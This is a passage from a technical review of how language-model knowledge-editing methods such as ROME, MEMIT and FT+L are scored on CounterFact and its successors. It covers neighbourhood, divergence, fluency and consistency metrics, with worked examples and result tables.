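Researchers could easily run a direct control by taking facts that the unedited model knows, adding "not" to the prompts, and counting how often the model still gives the true object. If it wrote "French" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" about as often as the edited model writes "English", the inserted fact would be behaving much like any other. If it wrote "French" much less often, Liu and colleagues' account of a shortcut would be much stronger.

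The true-or-false test has a better control. Before the edit, the model had answered "false" for nearly all the statements counted, so the edit very likely caused any change to "true". After the edit, between 46% and 77% of the counted answers were "true" on Llama 3, but only 27% to 37% were on Qwen2.5. On Llama 3, a good part of the inserted knowledge therefore carried over to a task in which the new object was no longer the answer, which is hard to explain if the editors had only created a word association. The difference between the two models is as striking as the difference between the editors, which suggests that the model matters at least as much as the editing method.

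The scoring makes these figures somewhat too low. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model classified as true both before and after the edit, but kept those that changed from true to false. Suppose a model classifies 800 statements as false and 200 as true before editing. After editing, it classifies 640 of the 800 as true and 50 of the 200 as false. The edit worked for 80% of the statements that could show a success, but the reported accuracy would be 640 / 850, or 75%.

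The change in format may also have contributed to the drop. The editing methods used short, unfinished sentences, while the test used a chat prompt with instructions to act as a strict fact-checker. Some edits may have failed because of this unfamiliar context rather than because the model had learned a shortcut.

### Reversed statements, other names and longer passages

Every paraphrase in CounterFact gives the subject and has the model predict the object. ROME's edits work only in that direction, so a PS of 99% does not mean that the model would name Gazi University when asked which Turkish university has its headquarters in Glasgow. Reversed prompts are harder to score because many subjects can share an object. For example, "The headquarters in Glasgow belong to" has dozens of correct continuations rather than one.

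The paraphrases also keep the subject's name the same. Other prompts might use a university's Turkish name, "Gazi Üniversitesi", or describe an actress as the star of a particular film. ROME ties its edit to the model's internal state at the last token of the name in the record. A different name or a description produces a different state, so the edit may have little effect on those prompts. How well it carries over probably depends on how similarly the model represents the two names, but CounterFact has no prompts to test this.

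Bare, one-sentence prompts may also make methods look better than they are. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim et al., 2025) compared seven techniques for controlling how a model uses information in its prompt, across 11 models and three datasets. One dataset was a CounterFact-style set in which a short sentence contradicts what the model has memorized, such as a statement that Barack Obama was born in France. The other two, Natural Questions and DRUID, were more realistic. Natural Questions used passages from Wikipedia, and DRUID used real claims and evidence from the internet.

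On the contradictory CounterFact sentences, three of the techniques (choosing a better prompt, fine-tuning, and suppressing the parts of the model that recall memorized facts) gave almost perfect scores for every model they were applied to. None improved scores as much on the other two datasets. Hagström and colleagues conclude that success on simple synthetic prompts can predict performance on natural text poorly.

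Hagström and colleagues also found that, without any of the techniques, larger models generally did better on the two realistic datasets but worse on the CounterFact sentences. They suggest that larger models rely more on their memory and that a single short sentence is often not enough to override it.

These results are only indirect evidence about PS. Hagström and colleagues built a new CounterFact set from facts that the model Pythia 6.9B had memorized, and none of the techniques was meant to insert a single fact into a model's weights. The datasets also differ in difficulty, length and type of answer, so templated wording can't account for the whole gap. To isolate the wording's effect on editing, researchers would need to test the same edits on CounterFact's paraphrases and on natural passages about the same facts, with the same two answers and the same scoring rule.

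## The neighbourhood score and how easy the neighbours are

On neighbourhood prompts, the two-way comparison runs in the opposite direction, because an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should leave the Louvre in Paris. The Neighbourhood Score (NS) is the share of prompts on which the true object stays more probable than the new one, and the Neighbourhood Magnitude (NM) is the average gap:

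NS = share of neighbourhood prompts with P(o^c) > P(o*)

NM = mean of P(o^c) − P(o*) over the neighbourhood prompts

Suppose that after the edit the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30 and "Rome" 0.02 as the location of the Louvre. For a little-known Paris museum, it gives "Paris" 0.04 and "Rome" 0.06. "Paris" is more probable on one of the two prompts, so NS is 50%. The gaps are 0.28 and −0.02, which average 0.13, so NM is 13.

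### Why the neighbours share the true object

Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because they expected them to be close to the edited subject in the model's latent space, where a linear edit to a layer is more likely to disturb them.

ROME's update formula shows why closeness matters. ROME changes a layer's weight matrix W so that the edited subject's key k* produces a new value v* instead of the old output Wk*. For another subject with key k, the same update shifts the layer's output by

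(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a key that has no overlap with k* in this sense. If it is 0.1 for the Louvre, the Louvre's output moves a tenth as far as the Eiffel Tower's, and in the same direction.

The formula supports testing similar subjects, but it doesn't show that subjects with the same object are similar. Gazi University's neighbours include an airline and a bank but no university in Istanbul, even though the model may well represent such a university as more similar to Gazi University than the airline or the bank. Harder neighbours could exist outside the pool. The evidence for choosing neighbours that share an object is indirect. Fine-tuning lowers NS sharply, while its side effects barely showed up on zsRE's random questions.

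The wording of a neighbourhood prompt matters as well as its subject. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested AlphaEdit on prompts about other subjects, once in the wording of the edit and once in very different wording. The model's most probable next token changed on 56.6% of the similarly worded prompts and 49.3% of the others. These rates are probably so high because the model held many edits rather than one. CounterFact mixes the two kinds of prompt, and in the Gazi University record only two of the ten neighbourhood prompts reuse the edit's template. A set in which every prompt reused it would probably be somewhat harder.

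### Failures that precede the edit

Before any editing, GPT-2 XL has a neighbourhood score (NS) of 78.1 and GPT-J has 83.0, so GPT-2 XL already fails more than a fifth of the neighbourhood prompts. The two models prefer the true object on 77.8% and 83.7% of the edit prompts, respectively, so they recall the neighbours' facts about as well as the facts chosen for editing.

A pass doesn't prove that the model knows the fact, either. The metric compares the same two answers for all ten prompts in a record. A model that generally assigns "French" a higher probability than "Estonian" in prompts about languages could do so for every neighbour without knowing anything about them.

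Meng and colleagues obtained the following results from single edits. The changes are differences from the unedited model, in percentage points.

| Editor | NS, GPT-2 XL | Change | NM, GPT-2 XL | NS, GPT-J | Change | NM, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 78.1 | – | 5.0 | 83.0 | – | 7.3 |
| ROME | 75.4 | −2.7 | 4.2 | 78.9 | −4.1 | 5.2 |
| KN | 72.9 | −5.2 | 3.7 | – | – | – |
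| FT+L | 70.3 | −7.8 | 3.5 | 78.6 | −4.4 | 6.8 |
| FT | 40.4 | −37.7 | −6.2 | 10.3 | −72.7 | −50.7 |
| MEND | 37.9 | −40.2 | −11.6 | 53.9 | −29.1 | −6.0 |
| KE | 30.9 | −47.2 | −11.0 | – | – | – |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | 6.9 | −71.2 | −63.2 | – | – | – |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 5.5 | −72.6 | −69.9 | – | – | – |

NS is good at detecting severe bleedover. After fine-tuning, GPT-J preferred the new object on almost 90% of neighbourhood prompts, compared with 17% before the edit. Forgetting alone would not push NS so far below 50%, so fine-tuning must have promoted the new object for subjects unrelated to the edit.

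High scores are harder to interpret. KN has the second-highest NS of any editor on GPT-2 XL, but it rarely inserted the new fact, and an editor that did nothing would score 78.1. On GPT-J, ROME and FT+L differ by 0.3 points, well within their error margins of 1.2 points each.

NS combines facts lost with facts gained, so it also doesn't measure the share of facts that an edit preserves. Suppose two editors are tested on the same 1,000 neighbourhood prompts, and the unedited model passes 780 of them.

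| Outcome | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass before, pass after | 750 | 600 |
| Pass before, fail after | 30 | 180 |
| Fail before, pass after | 10 | 160 |
| Fail before, fail after | 210 | 60 |
| NS after the edit | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Share of earlier passes kept | 96.2% | 76.9% |

Editor B reverses six times as many correct preferences as editor A, but its NS is the same because it also reverses many wrong ones. Those corrections aren't a sign of quality, because an edit about the Eiffel Tower contains no information about other buildings and can only correct the model's preferences about them by accident.

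The published averages only loosely bound the share of neighbourhood prompts that passed before an edit and failed after it. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, NS fell from 78.1 to 75.4, so at least 2.7% of all the prompts must have switched from passing to failing. At most 24.6% did, because that is the total share that failed after the edits. As a share of the prompts that originally passed, the loss is between 3.5% and 31.5%.

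Recording each prompt's result before and after the edit would show which failures the edit caused. In the SUIT paper, Park and colleagues partly did this by using the model's own earlier response as the reference. A neighbourhood prompt passes if the first one to four tokens of that response stay exactly the same. The unedited model therefore scores 100% by construction, and any shortfall comes from changes the editor caused. The rule is also stricter than NS because it counts even a harmless change of wording as a failure.

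The original form of NS is still used. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes the neighbourhood prompts as a stress test of whether an edit changes only the intended fact. It reports GPT-J's NS both before the edits (83.4) and after them (about 75.5), so readers can subtract the baseline.

### CounterFact+ and the mention of the edited subject

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, argue that the neighbourhood test is too easy, partly because its prompts never mention the edited subject. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such associations "loud facts". A prompt about another museum that doesn't mention the Louvre is unlikely to reveal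 a loud fact.

Their other objection is that NS and NM compare only two answers. In the same example, mentioning the Louvre also raised the model's score for "Vatican", which is neither the true object nor the new one. Results from Rizwan and colleagues suggest that such changes are common. The top token changed on 56.6% of the similarly worded prompts, but an object that the edits had inserted for that relation was among the 20 most probable tokens only 2.3% of the time, so nearly all of the new top tokens must have been something else. NS registers such a change only if the true object also becomes less probable than the new one.

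Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+ to address the first objection. It puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. The prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer is still "French", and the subjects and the scoring rule stay the same.

For the second objection, they introduced the neighbourhood KL divergence (NKL), which compares the whole next-token distribution before and after the edit:

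NKL = Σ_w P(w) × log(P(w) / P*(w))

P is the unedited model's distribution, P* is the edited model's, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. NKL is zero if the edit leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as the two distributions become more different. The published score is an average over all neighbourhood prompts.

Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and changes the model's predictions for the Louvre as follows.

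| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Rome" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Vatican" | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All others together | 0.50 | 0.10 |

"Paris" still leads "Rome" by 0.35, so neither NS nor NM changes, although the most likely token is now "Vatican". If the other tokens all shrink in proportion, NKL is 0.05 × log(0.05/0.45) + 0.50 × log(0.50/0.10), or about 0.69. NKL needs no correct answer and has no baseline problem. But it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and would also rise if the model began to write "the" before the name of a city.

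In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested FT+L, ROME and MEMIT with single edits. The table gives the neighbourhood score (NS) as a percentage. The loss beyond the baseline is the unedited model's score on CounterFact+ minus the edited model's score.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | Loss beyond baseline | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ | Loss beyond baseline |
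|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 78 | 52 | – | 83 | 63 | – |
| FT+L | 71 | 38 | 14 | 79 | 54 | 9 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 38 | 79 | 33 | 30 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 20 | 82 | 40 | 23 |

On CounterFact's own prompts, the three editors lower GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score by 1 to 7 points, and FT+L does worst. When the edited statement precedes the prompt, FT+L does best and ROME worst. FT+L also does best on GPT-J, but its edits often fail to carry over to paraphrases.

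### The effect of repeating the new object

The unedited models lose 26 and 20 points on CounterFact+, so the added sentence misleads models even without an edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recency bias, a model's tendency to favour words it has just read, as the cause. ROME's 62-point fall on GPT-2 XL, from 76 to 14, therefore overstates the damage from editing, because the unedited model also falls by 26 points.

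Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, report a similar but smaller effect. They had models complete sentences about recent entities by choosing among several options. Putting the definition of a random, unrelated entity in front lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, a model of similar size. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but the smaller loss suggests that much of the 26-point loss on CounterFact+ occurs because the added sentence names the rival answer, not just because it is distracting.

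Subtracting the baseline is only a rough correction. Repeating "English" brings the probabilities of the two answers closer together on many prompts. A small change from the edit can then reverse their order, even if it might not have on the original prompts. NM helps because it doesn't depend on which side of a tie a prompt falls. On unedited GPT-2 XL, NM rises from 0.05 to 0.08 with the added sentence, probably because the sentence makes the right type of answer more likely. After ROME edits it falls from 0.04 to −0.38, which is far too much for near-ties to explain. After MEMIT edits it falls from 0.05 to −0.06, and after FT+L edits from 0.03 to 0.01.

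NKL is a better control for the confound. It compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, so any effect that the added sentence has on both models equally does not raise the score. These are the averages, in millionths:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT+L | 7.2 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 1.5 | 33 | 3.5 | 18 |
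| MEMIT | 0.29 | 9.0 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

On GPT-2 XL, the added sentence multiplies ROME's divergence by 22 and MEMIT's by 31, but FT+L's by only 1.3. Recency bias in the unedited model can't produce such increases. NKL also ranks the methods slightly differently from NS. On CounterFact+, MEMIT still has the lowest divergence of the three on GPT-2 XL, slightly below FT+L's, but FT+L has the lowest on GPT-J.

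The published KL divergences are too small to be sums over the vocabulary, so they are useful only for comparison with one another. ROME lowers the average gap between the two objects' probabilities on CounterFact+ by 0.46. For single-token answers, this requires moving at least 0.23 of the total probability on average, so by Pinsker's inequality (KL ≥ 2 × 0.23²) the average divergence must be at least 0.1. The published value for ROME is 0.000033. The code probably averaged over the vocabulary's roughly 50,000 tokens instead of summing, in which case ROME's true divergence would be about 1.7.

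### Damaged neighbours or a loud subject

An editor can do badly on CounterFact+ because it damaged what the model knows about Montesquieu or because it made the model respond too strongly to the name Danielle Darrieux. The scores on the original prompts support the second explanation. Those prompts don't mention Darrieux, and ROME lowers GPT-2 XL's score on them by only 2 points, so the model must still have most of the neighbours' facts.

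Wang, Tang and colleagues tested this more directly in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025). They used 1,683 facts, half from CounterFact and half from a similar collection of false facts, and scored ROME edits to GPT-J on prompts of the CounterFact+ type. The edited model gave the new object an average probability of 24.9% and the true one 10.5%. They then reran the prompts, replacing the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with the original model's.

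Restoring the original attention lowered the new object's probability by 54.0% and raised the true object's by 28.6%, to about 13.4%, close to the unedited model's 13.8%. The true object's probability recovered with the edited feed-forward weights still in place, so those weights had not erased the neighbours' facts. The edited model's attention to the edited subject's name had been too strong. Across prompts, the shift in attention to that name correlated with the probability of the wrong answer (0.55).

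CounterFact+ therefore seems to measure mainly how much a model over-responds to the edited subject. This over-response is a real fault, since a text about the Eiffel Tower may easily mention the Louvre as well, but it affects only texts that mention the edited subject. A low CounterFact+ score usually doesn't mean that the model has forgotten where the Louvre is.

Two other opening sentences would separate the remaining causes. "Danielle Darrieux appeared in many films" names the edited subject without the new object, and "The mother tongue of Douglas Adams is English" names the new object without the edited subject. If an edited model did much worse than the unedited one only after the sentence about Darrieux, her name would be the cause.

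Wang and colleagues also provide CounterFact+ scores for newer models and for PMET. All are percentages from single edits.

| Model | None (unedited) | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 62.0 | 30.4 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.3 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 58.3 | 8.8 | 16.2 | 7.4 |

In all nine cases, ordinary NS stayed within 8 points of the unedited model's score, while the losses on CounterFact+ ranged from 12 to 51 points. The GPT-J results agree well with the earlier ones, but the ranking of the editors depends on the model. ROME does worse than MEMIT on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but much better on Llama 3. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had seen tentative signs that the losses are smaller in larger models, but the results for GPT-NeoX, the largest model in the table, don't support this.

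An editor that stores its changes separately can have the same problem. WISE keeps edits in a side memory, with a gate that controls when that memory is used. On GPT-J, it had an ordinary NS of 67.1 but scored only 5.9 on prompts of the CounterFact+ type.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to penalise, during editing, attention heads that focus on the subject more than any head in the same layer did before the edit. For ROME on GPT-J, this raised the CounterFact+ score from 30.4 to 49.4 and lowered the paraphrase score from 99.6 to 96.4. Ordinary NS rose only from 80.3 to 80.9, so a researcher who relied on the original neighbourhood prompts would have seen a slightly lower paraphrase score and almost no benefit.

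### Other facts about the edited subject

CounterFact's neighbours are always other subjects, so NS can't detect whether an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location has also changed what the model outputs about its architect or height. CounterFact+ prompts mention the edited subject but still test a fact about a different one. Editors such as ROME attach the new fact to the subject's name, so the subject's other facts are the obvious place to look for harm.

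Wang and colleagues tested such facts with a two-way comparison between the correct answer and the edit's new object. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model completes "The color of Eiffel Tower is" and passes if it gives the right colour a higher probability than "New York". This should be very easy, because a city isn't a colour. Unedited GPT-J passed 79.7% of these tests. After single edits, it passed 11.9% with ROME, 25.8% with MEMIT and 27.7% with PMET. Llama 3 fell from 92.7% to 29.4% with ROME, 17.4% with MEMIT and 19.8% with PMET.

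*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose, FINE-KED, and an editor, DiKE, which is designed to separate the edited attribute from the subject's other attributes. The table shows the paper's scores for each editor on same-subject facts beside that editor's NS on CounterFact. The two tests may use different scoring rules, so each score is best compared with the unedited model's score in the same column.

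| Editor | NS, GPT-J | Same subject, GPT-J | NS, Llama 3 | Same subject, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 81.0 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 80.9 |
| FT | 9.8 | 65.9 | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| MEND | 52.1 | 65.4 | 36.0 | 65.2 |
| ROME | 75.9 | 50.3 | 77.3 | 53.0 |
| MEMIT | 79.2 | 59.7 | 80.9 | 61.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.3 | 57.2 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| DiKE | 79.3 | 71.3 | 82.8 | 70.6 |

On GPT-J, ROME loses 5 points on neighbours and 37 on the subject's other facts, while fine-tuning loses 71 and 22 respectively. Fine-tuning seems to link the new object to the wording of the prompt, so the error spreads to other subjects with the same relation. ROME links it to the subject, so the error spreads to the subject's other relations. CounterFact tests for spread to other subjects but not to other relations, which gives an advantage to ROME and the editors based on it.

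AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to protect unrelated knowledge, but it preserves GPT-J's other facts about the edited subject no better than MEMIT does. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the constraint being derived from a broad sample of general text, which contains little information about any one subject's other attributes.

An editor can also do better on other facts about the same subject but worse on other subjects. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) added unrelated facts about the same subject to CounterFact and found that ROME and PMET failed on them. The paper's editor, RETS, makes the change at the relation's last token instead of the subject's. RETS did more than 30% better on the added facts, but lost about 20% on paraphrases and 10% on other subjects. Without an extra constraint tying the edit to its subject, the score for other subjects on GPT-2 XL fell by a further 35%. An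 evaluation that tests only same-subject facts or only other subjects will favour whichever design does better on that test.

Same-subject tests are harder to build than CounterFact's neighbour tests, because some of a subject's other facts ought to change. If an edit gives a person a new mother, that person's siblings, aunts and uncles may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) handles this in its dataset, RippleEdits, with a handwritten list of which relations depend on which. Only the relations outside the list must stay the same. The dataset also tests relations with several correct answers, where the model should keep the old answers when it learns a new one. Testing on CounterFact's neighbours avoids most judgments about which facts should change, which is a practical reason for using them.

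*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used RippleEdits to count losses separately from gains. Its negative ripple rate is the share of facts meant to stay the same that the model got right before the edit and wrong after it. On GPT-J, the rate was 65.9% for both ROME and MEMIT, 66.3% for PMET and 71.2% for AlphaEdit. GLAME, an editor that uses a knowledge graph to pass changes on to related facts, had the lowest rate, at 54.5%. Under this definition, facts the model never knew count in the total but can't count as losses, so the loss rate among known facts was higher unless the unknown ones had been filtered out beforehand.

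All these tests change one fact about a subject at a time. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) points out that the usual procedure then moves on to a new subject, so it can miss interference between several edits to the same subject. Zhang and colleagues applied up to eight edits to one subject together, and ROME's scores fell sharply as the number of edits grew.

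## The fluency and consistency scores

The efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores all compare two probabilities at the end of a prompt, so a model can do well on them and still generate poor text. CounterFact has two more scores for the text that the edited model generates from the generation prompts. Meng and colleagues measure fluency with Generation Entropy (GE), which falls when the text repeats itself. They measure consistency with the Reference Score (RS), which rises when the text's vocabulary resembles that of Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new object.

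### Generation Entropy

GE is based on how often each sequence of two or three words occurs in a text. If f(k) is the share of all n-word sequences that are the sequence k, the entropy in bits is

H_n = −Σ_k f(k) × log₂ f(k)

A text of five different words has four pairs, each with a share of 1/4, so H₂ is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the text repeats one word five times, its only distinct pair has a share of 1, and H₂ is 0.

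GE combines H₂ and H₃. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues print the weights as 2/3 and 4/3, which add up to 2, but the ROME paper calls GE a weighted average, whose weights should add up to 1. The published values fit the average. The sample passages in the ROME paper are roughly 70 to 90 words long. An 80-word passage that never repeats a pair or a triple has an H₂ of 6.30 and an H₃ of 6.29. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, that gives 6.29 bits, and with the printed weights 12.58. Unedited GPT-2 XL has a GE of 626.6, so the published figure is very probably

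GE = 100 × (H₂/3 + 2H₃/3)

| Text | H₂ | H₃ | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gazi University moved to Glasgow" | 2.00 | 1.58 | 172 |
| "medicine for medicine for medicine" | 1.00 | 0.92 | 95 |
| "medicine" five times | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The first row has no repetition, but its GE is far below 626.6 because a short text contains few sequences. A 40-word passage can score at most 526, so GE is comparable only between texts of similar length.

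A higher GE is also not always better. A list of random words would repeat almost nothing and so score higher than ordinary prose, which repeats phrases such as "of the". The tables in both papers mark GE as a score to maximize, but Meng and colleagues also write in the MEMIT paper that it should stay close to the unedited model's value, which is more sensible.

### The Reference Score

RS compares word counts, after giving more weight to rare words. The weighting is called TF-IDF, for term frequency and inverse document frequency. In its simplest form, a word's weight in a text is

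(number of times the word occurs in the text) × log(number of documents / number of documents containing the word)

The documents are a large background collection. A word that occurs in all of them, such as "the", gets a weight of log 1, which is 0. Each text becomes a list of weights, one per word in the vocabulary, and RS is the cosine similarity of two such lists a and b:

cosine = Σ_w a_w b_w / (√Σ_w a_w² × √Σ_w b_w²)

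The cosine is 1 if the two texts use their weighted words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The papers report it multiplied by 100.

Suppose the collection has 1,000 documents. "City" occurs in 100 of them, and "Glasgow", "Clyde" and "Ankara" each occur in 10. With base-10 logarithms, each occurrence of "city" has a weight of 1 and each occurrence of a name has a weight of 2. This example uses only these four words. The reference article contains "city" twice, "Glasgow" twice and "Clyde" once.

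| Text | City | Glasgow | Clyde | Ankara | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference article | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | – |
| "The university is in the city of Glasgow" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 91 |
| "The university is in the city of Ankara" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| "The university is not in Glasgow or near the Clyde" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 87 |
| "Glasgow Glasgow Glasgow" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| "Glasgow city Glasgow Clyde city" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

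For the second row, the calculation is (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (√24 × √5), or 0.91. RS correctly separates Glasgow from Ankara. But the sentence that denies the edited fact scores almost as high as the one that states it, and the meaningless string in the last row gets a perfect score. That string also has the highest GE possible for five words, because none of its pairs or triples repeats.

A single repeated word scores well here only because the reference article is so short. A real article has hundreds of weighted words, and "Glasgow" accounts for much less of the total weight.

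### The published columns

Meng and colleagues obtained these scores from single edits.

| Editor | GE, GPT-2 XL | RS, GPT-2 XL | GE, GPT-J | RS, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 626.6 | 31.9 | 621.8 | 29.8 |
| FT | 607.1 | 40.5 | 387.8 | 24.6 |
| FT+L | 621.4 | 37.4 | 622.8 | 35.5 |
| KN | 570.4 | 30.3 | – | – |
| KE | 586.6 | 31.2 | – | – |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | 383.0 | 24.5 | – | – |
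| MEND | 624.2 | 34.8 | 620.5 | 32.6 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 570.0 | 33.2 | – | – |
| ROME | 621.9 | 41.9 | 620.1 | 43.0 |

GE is easier to interpret as a number of equally common sequences, which is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. The unedited GPT-2 XL's 626.6 corresponds to about 77 different sequences per passage, ROME's 621.9 to 75, and fine-tuning's 607.1 to 67. The version of KE trained on CounterFact has only 14. GE clearly detects repetition this severe. After fine-tuning, for example, GPT-J continued a prompt about the parents of musician Garth Knox with "Frankfurt" over and over.

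GE differs very little among the editors that avoid such breakdowns. ROME and FT+L are half a point apart on GPT-2 XL, which is within their margins of error. On GPT-J, MEND, FT+L and ROME are within 2 points of the unedited model.

The published 95% margins can be used to estimate how much scores vary between records. Each margin is about 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of records, which was 7,500 for GPT-2 XL. This implies a standard deviation of about 13 points for the unedited model, 22 for ROME, 44 for FT+L and 180 for the CounterFact-trained KE. FT+L and ROME have nearly the same average, but FT+L's scores vary twice as much. FT+L probably leaves most passages intact and ruins a few. A drop of 340 points in 1.5% of records would account for both its average and its spread. ROME's losses seem to be smaller and to affect more records.

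The consistency score (RS) separates the editors better than the fluency score does. On GPT-2 XL, ROME raises RS by 10 points, fine-tuning by 8.6, FT+L by 5.5 and MEND by 2.9. Scores should be compared with 31.9 rather than zero, because the unedited model scores 31.9 with text that doesn't reflect the edit at all. MEND's 34.8 is therefore a small gain. The highest score an editor could realistically reach is unknown. It could be estimated by computing RS between pairs of real articles about subjects with the same object, but the tables in the ROME paper don't include this.

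RS covers only text about the edited subject, so fine-tuning's score of 40.5 doesn't measure the damage its edits did to facts about other subjects. After those edits, the true object was more probable than the new one on only 40.4% of neighbourhood prompts.

### What human raters preferred

Meng and colleagues also asked 15 unpaid volunteers to judge the text. The study covered 50 edits, and each volunteer rated ten sets of passages, so three people judged each edit. A set contained one passage from unedited GPT-2 XL, one from the model after a ROME edit and one from the model after an FT+L edit, in random order. The volunteers chose the most and least fluent passages, and those most and least consistent with an imagined world in which the inserted fact was true.

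The raters were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME than FT+L as the more consistent. This agrees with RS, which ranks ROME first, FT+L second and the unedited model last. On fluency, the raters favoured FT+L by a factor of 1.3. Meng and colleagues conclude that ROME causes some loss of fluency that their other metrics do not capture.

The fluency result is weaker than the consistency result. If the ratios compare how often each editor won, ROME won about 64% of the comparisons on consistency and 43% on fluency. With 150 independent ratings, the margin of error would be 8 percentage points, so the fluency result could be due to chance. The ratings aren't fully independent, because three people judged each set.

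GE scores on other models suggest the same loss. FT+L scores higher than ROME on GPT-2 Medium (626.1 against 625.0), GPT-2 Large (625.2 against 622.5) and GPT-J (622.8 against 620.1). The difference disappears only on GPT-2 XL, the model in the human study. FT+L's occasional breakdowns may be the reason. If about 1.5% of its edits fail badly, they lower its average GE, but a sample of 50 edits would contain only one or none of them.

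The raters also objected to faults other than repetition. For an edit that made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, the capital of Albania, the ROME passage moves abruptly from the Chinese language to China's economy and then to its currency. All three raters found the ROME passage the most consistent, but they thought the FT+L passage was more fluent, although it twice mentions a "Togrul Togrul", first as a president and then as an ethnic group. The repeated name would lower the FT+L passage's GE score, but GE does not measure changes of topic.

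Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, evaluate whole passages. Their volunteers also rated text from a ROME-edited Llama 2 below the unedited model's on most qualities, including naturalness. The paper reports that the earlier automatic measures generally correlate poorly with human ratings, though its human ratings cover only 12 CounterFact edits.

### Fluent text about the wrong thing

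An edit can make a model describe the subject as a different kind of thing without making the text less fluent. One record contains the false claim that Microsoft developed *Sonic Drift 2*, a Sega video game. After a ROME edit with this claim, GPT-2 XL generated text in which Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift and note that it is hard to detect quantitatively.

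Describing the game as office software doesn't lower GE, because the sentence is varied and grammatical. It may even raise RS. The reference texts are articles about other things that Microsoft developed, many of them presumably office programs or operating systems. A passage about office software therefore shares more words with them than one about a racing game from a new developer.

The opposite error is also possible, because a correct implication doesn't raise RS if it is expressed in unexpected words. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the ROME-edited GPT-2 XL placed it near Loch Lomond. Meng and colleagues consider this remarkable, since the model had connected the new location with other knowledge. RS rises only if the reference articles mention the lake or share other words with the passage.

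### The right words without the fact

Another record makes Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt. After a ROME edit, GPT-J wrote that his parents were from Frankfurt, "but he was born and raised in Hanover". This contradicts the edit, but Meng and colleagues say that ROME works well here and criticize only an invented name later in the passage. The word "Frankfurt" still raises RS, and "Hanover" probably does too if any reference article mentions it.

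Negation causes the same problem. After being fine-tuned on the statement that Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral", GPT-2 XL generated the claim that his greatest work is *not* the pastoral scenes in the Norwegian wilderness. Adding "not" hardly changes the TF-IDF weights.

RS does not depend on word order, so shuffling the words of a good passage would leave it unchanged. Shuffling would probably raise GE, because it would split up common pairs such as "of the". Readers therefore cannot use the two scores to distinguish a well-written passage from a scrambled copy.

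### Varied nonsense

Real collapsed models rarely produce scrambled encyclopedia text, and RS does much better on their output. Meng and colleagues obtained these scores after the 10,000 edits to GPT-J in the MEMIT paper. FT-W is fine-tuning with weight decay.

| Editor | GE | RS |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| MEMIT | 619.9 | 40.1 |
| MEND | 618.4 | 31.1 |
| ROME | 589.6 | 3.3 |
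| FT-W | 293.9 | 15.9 |

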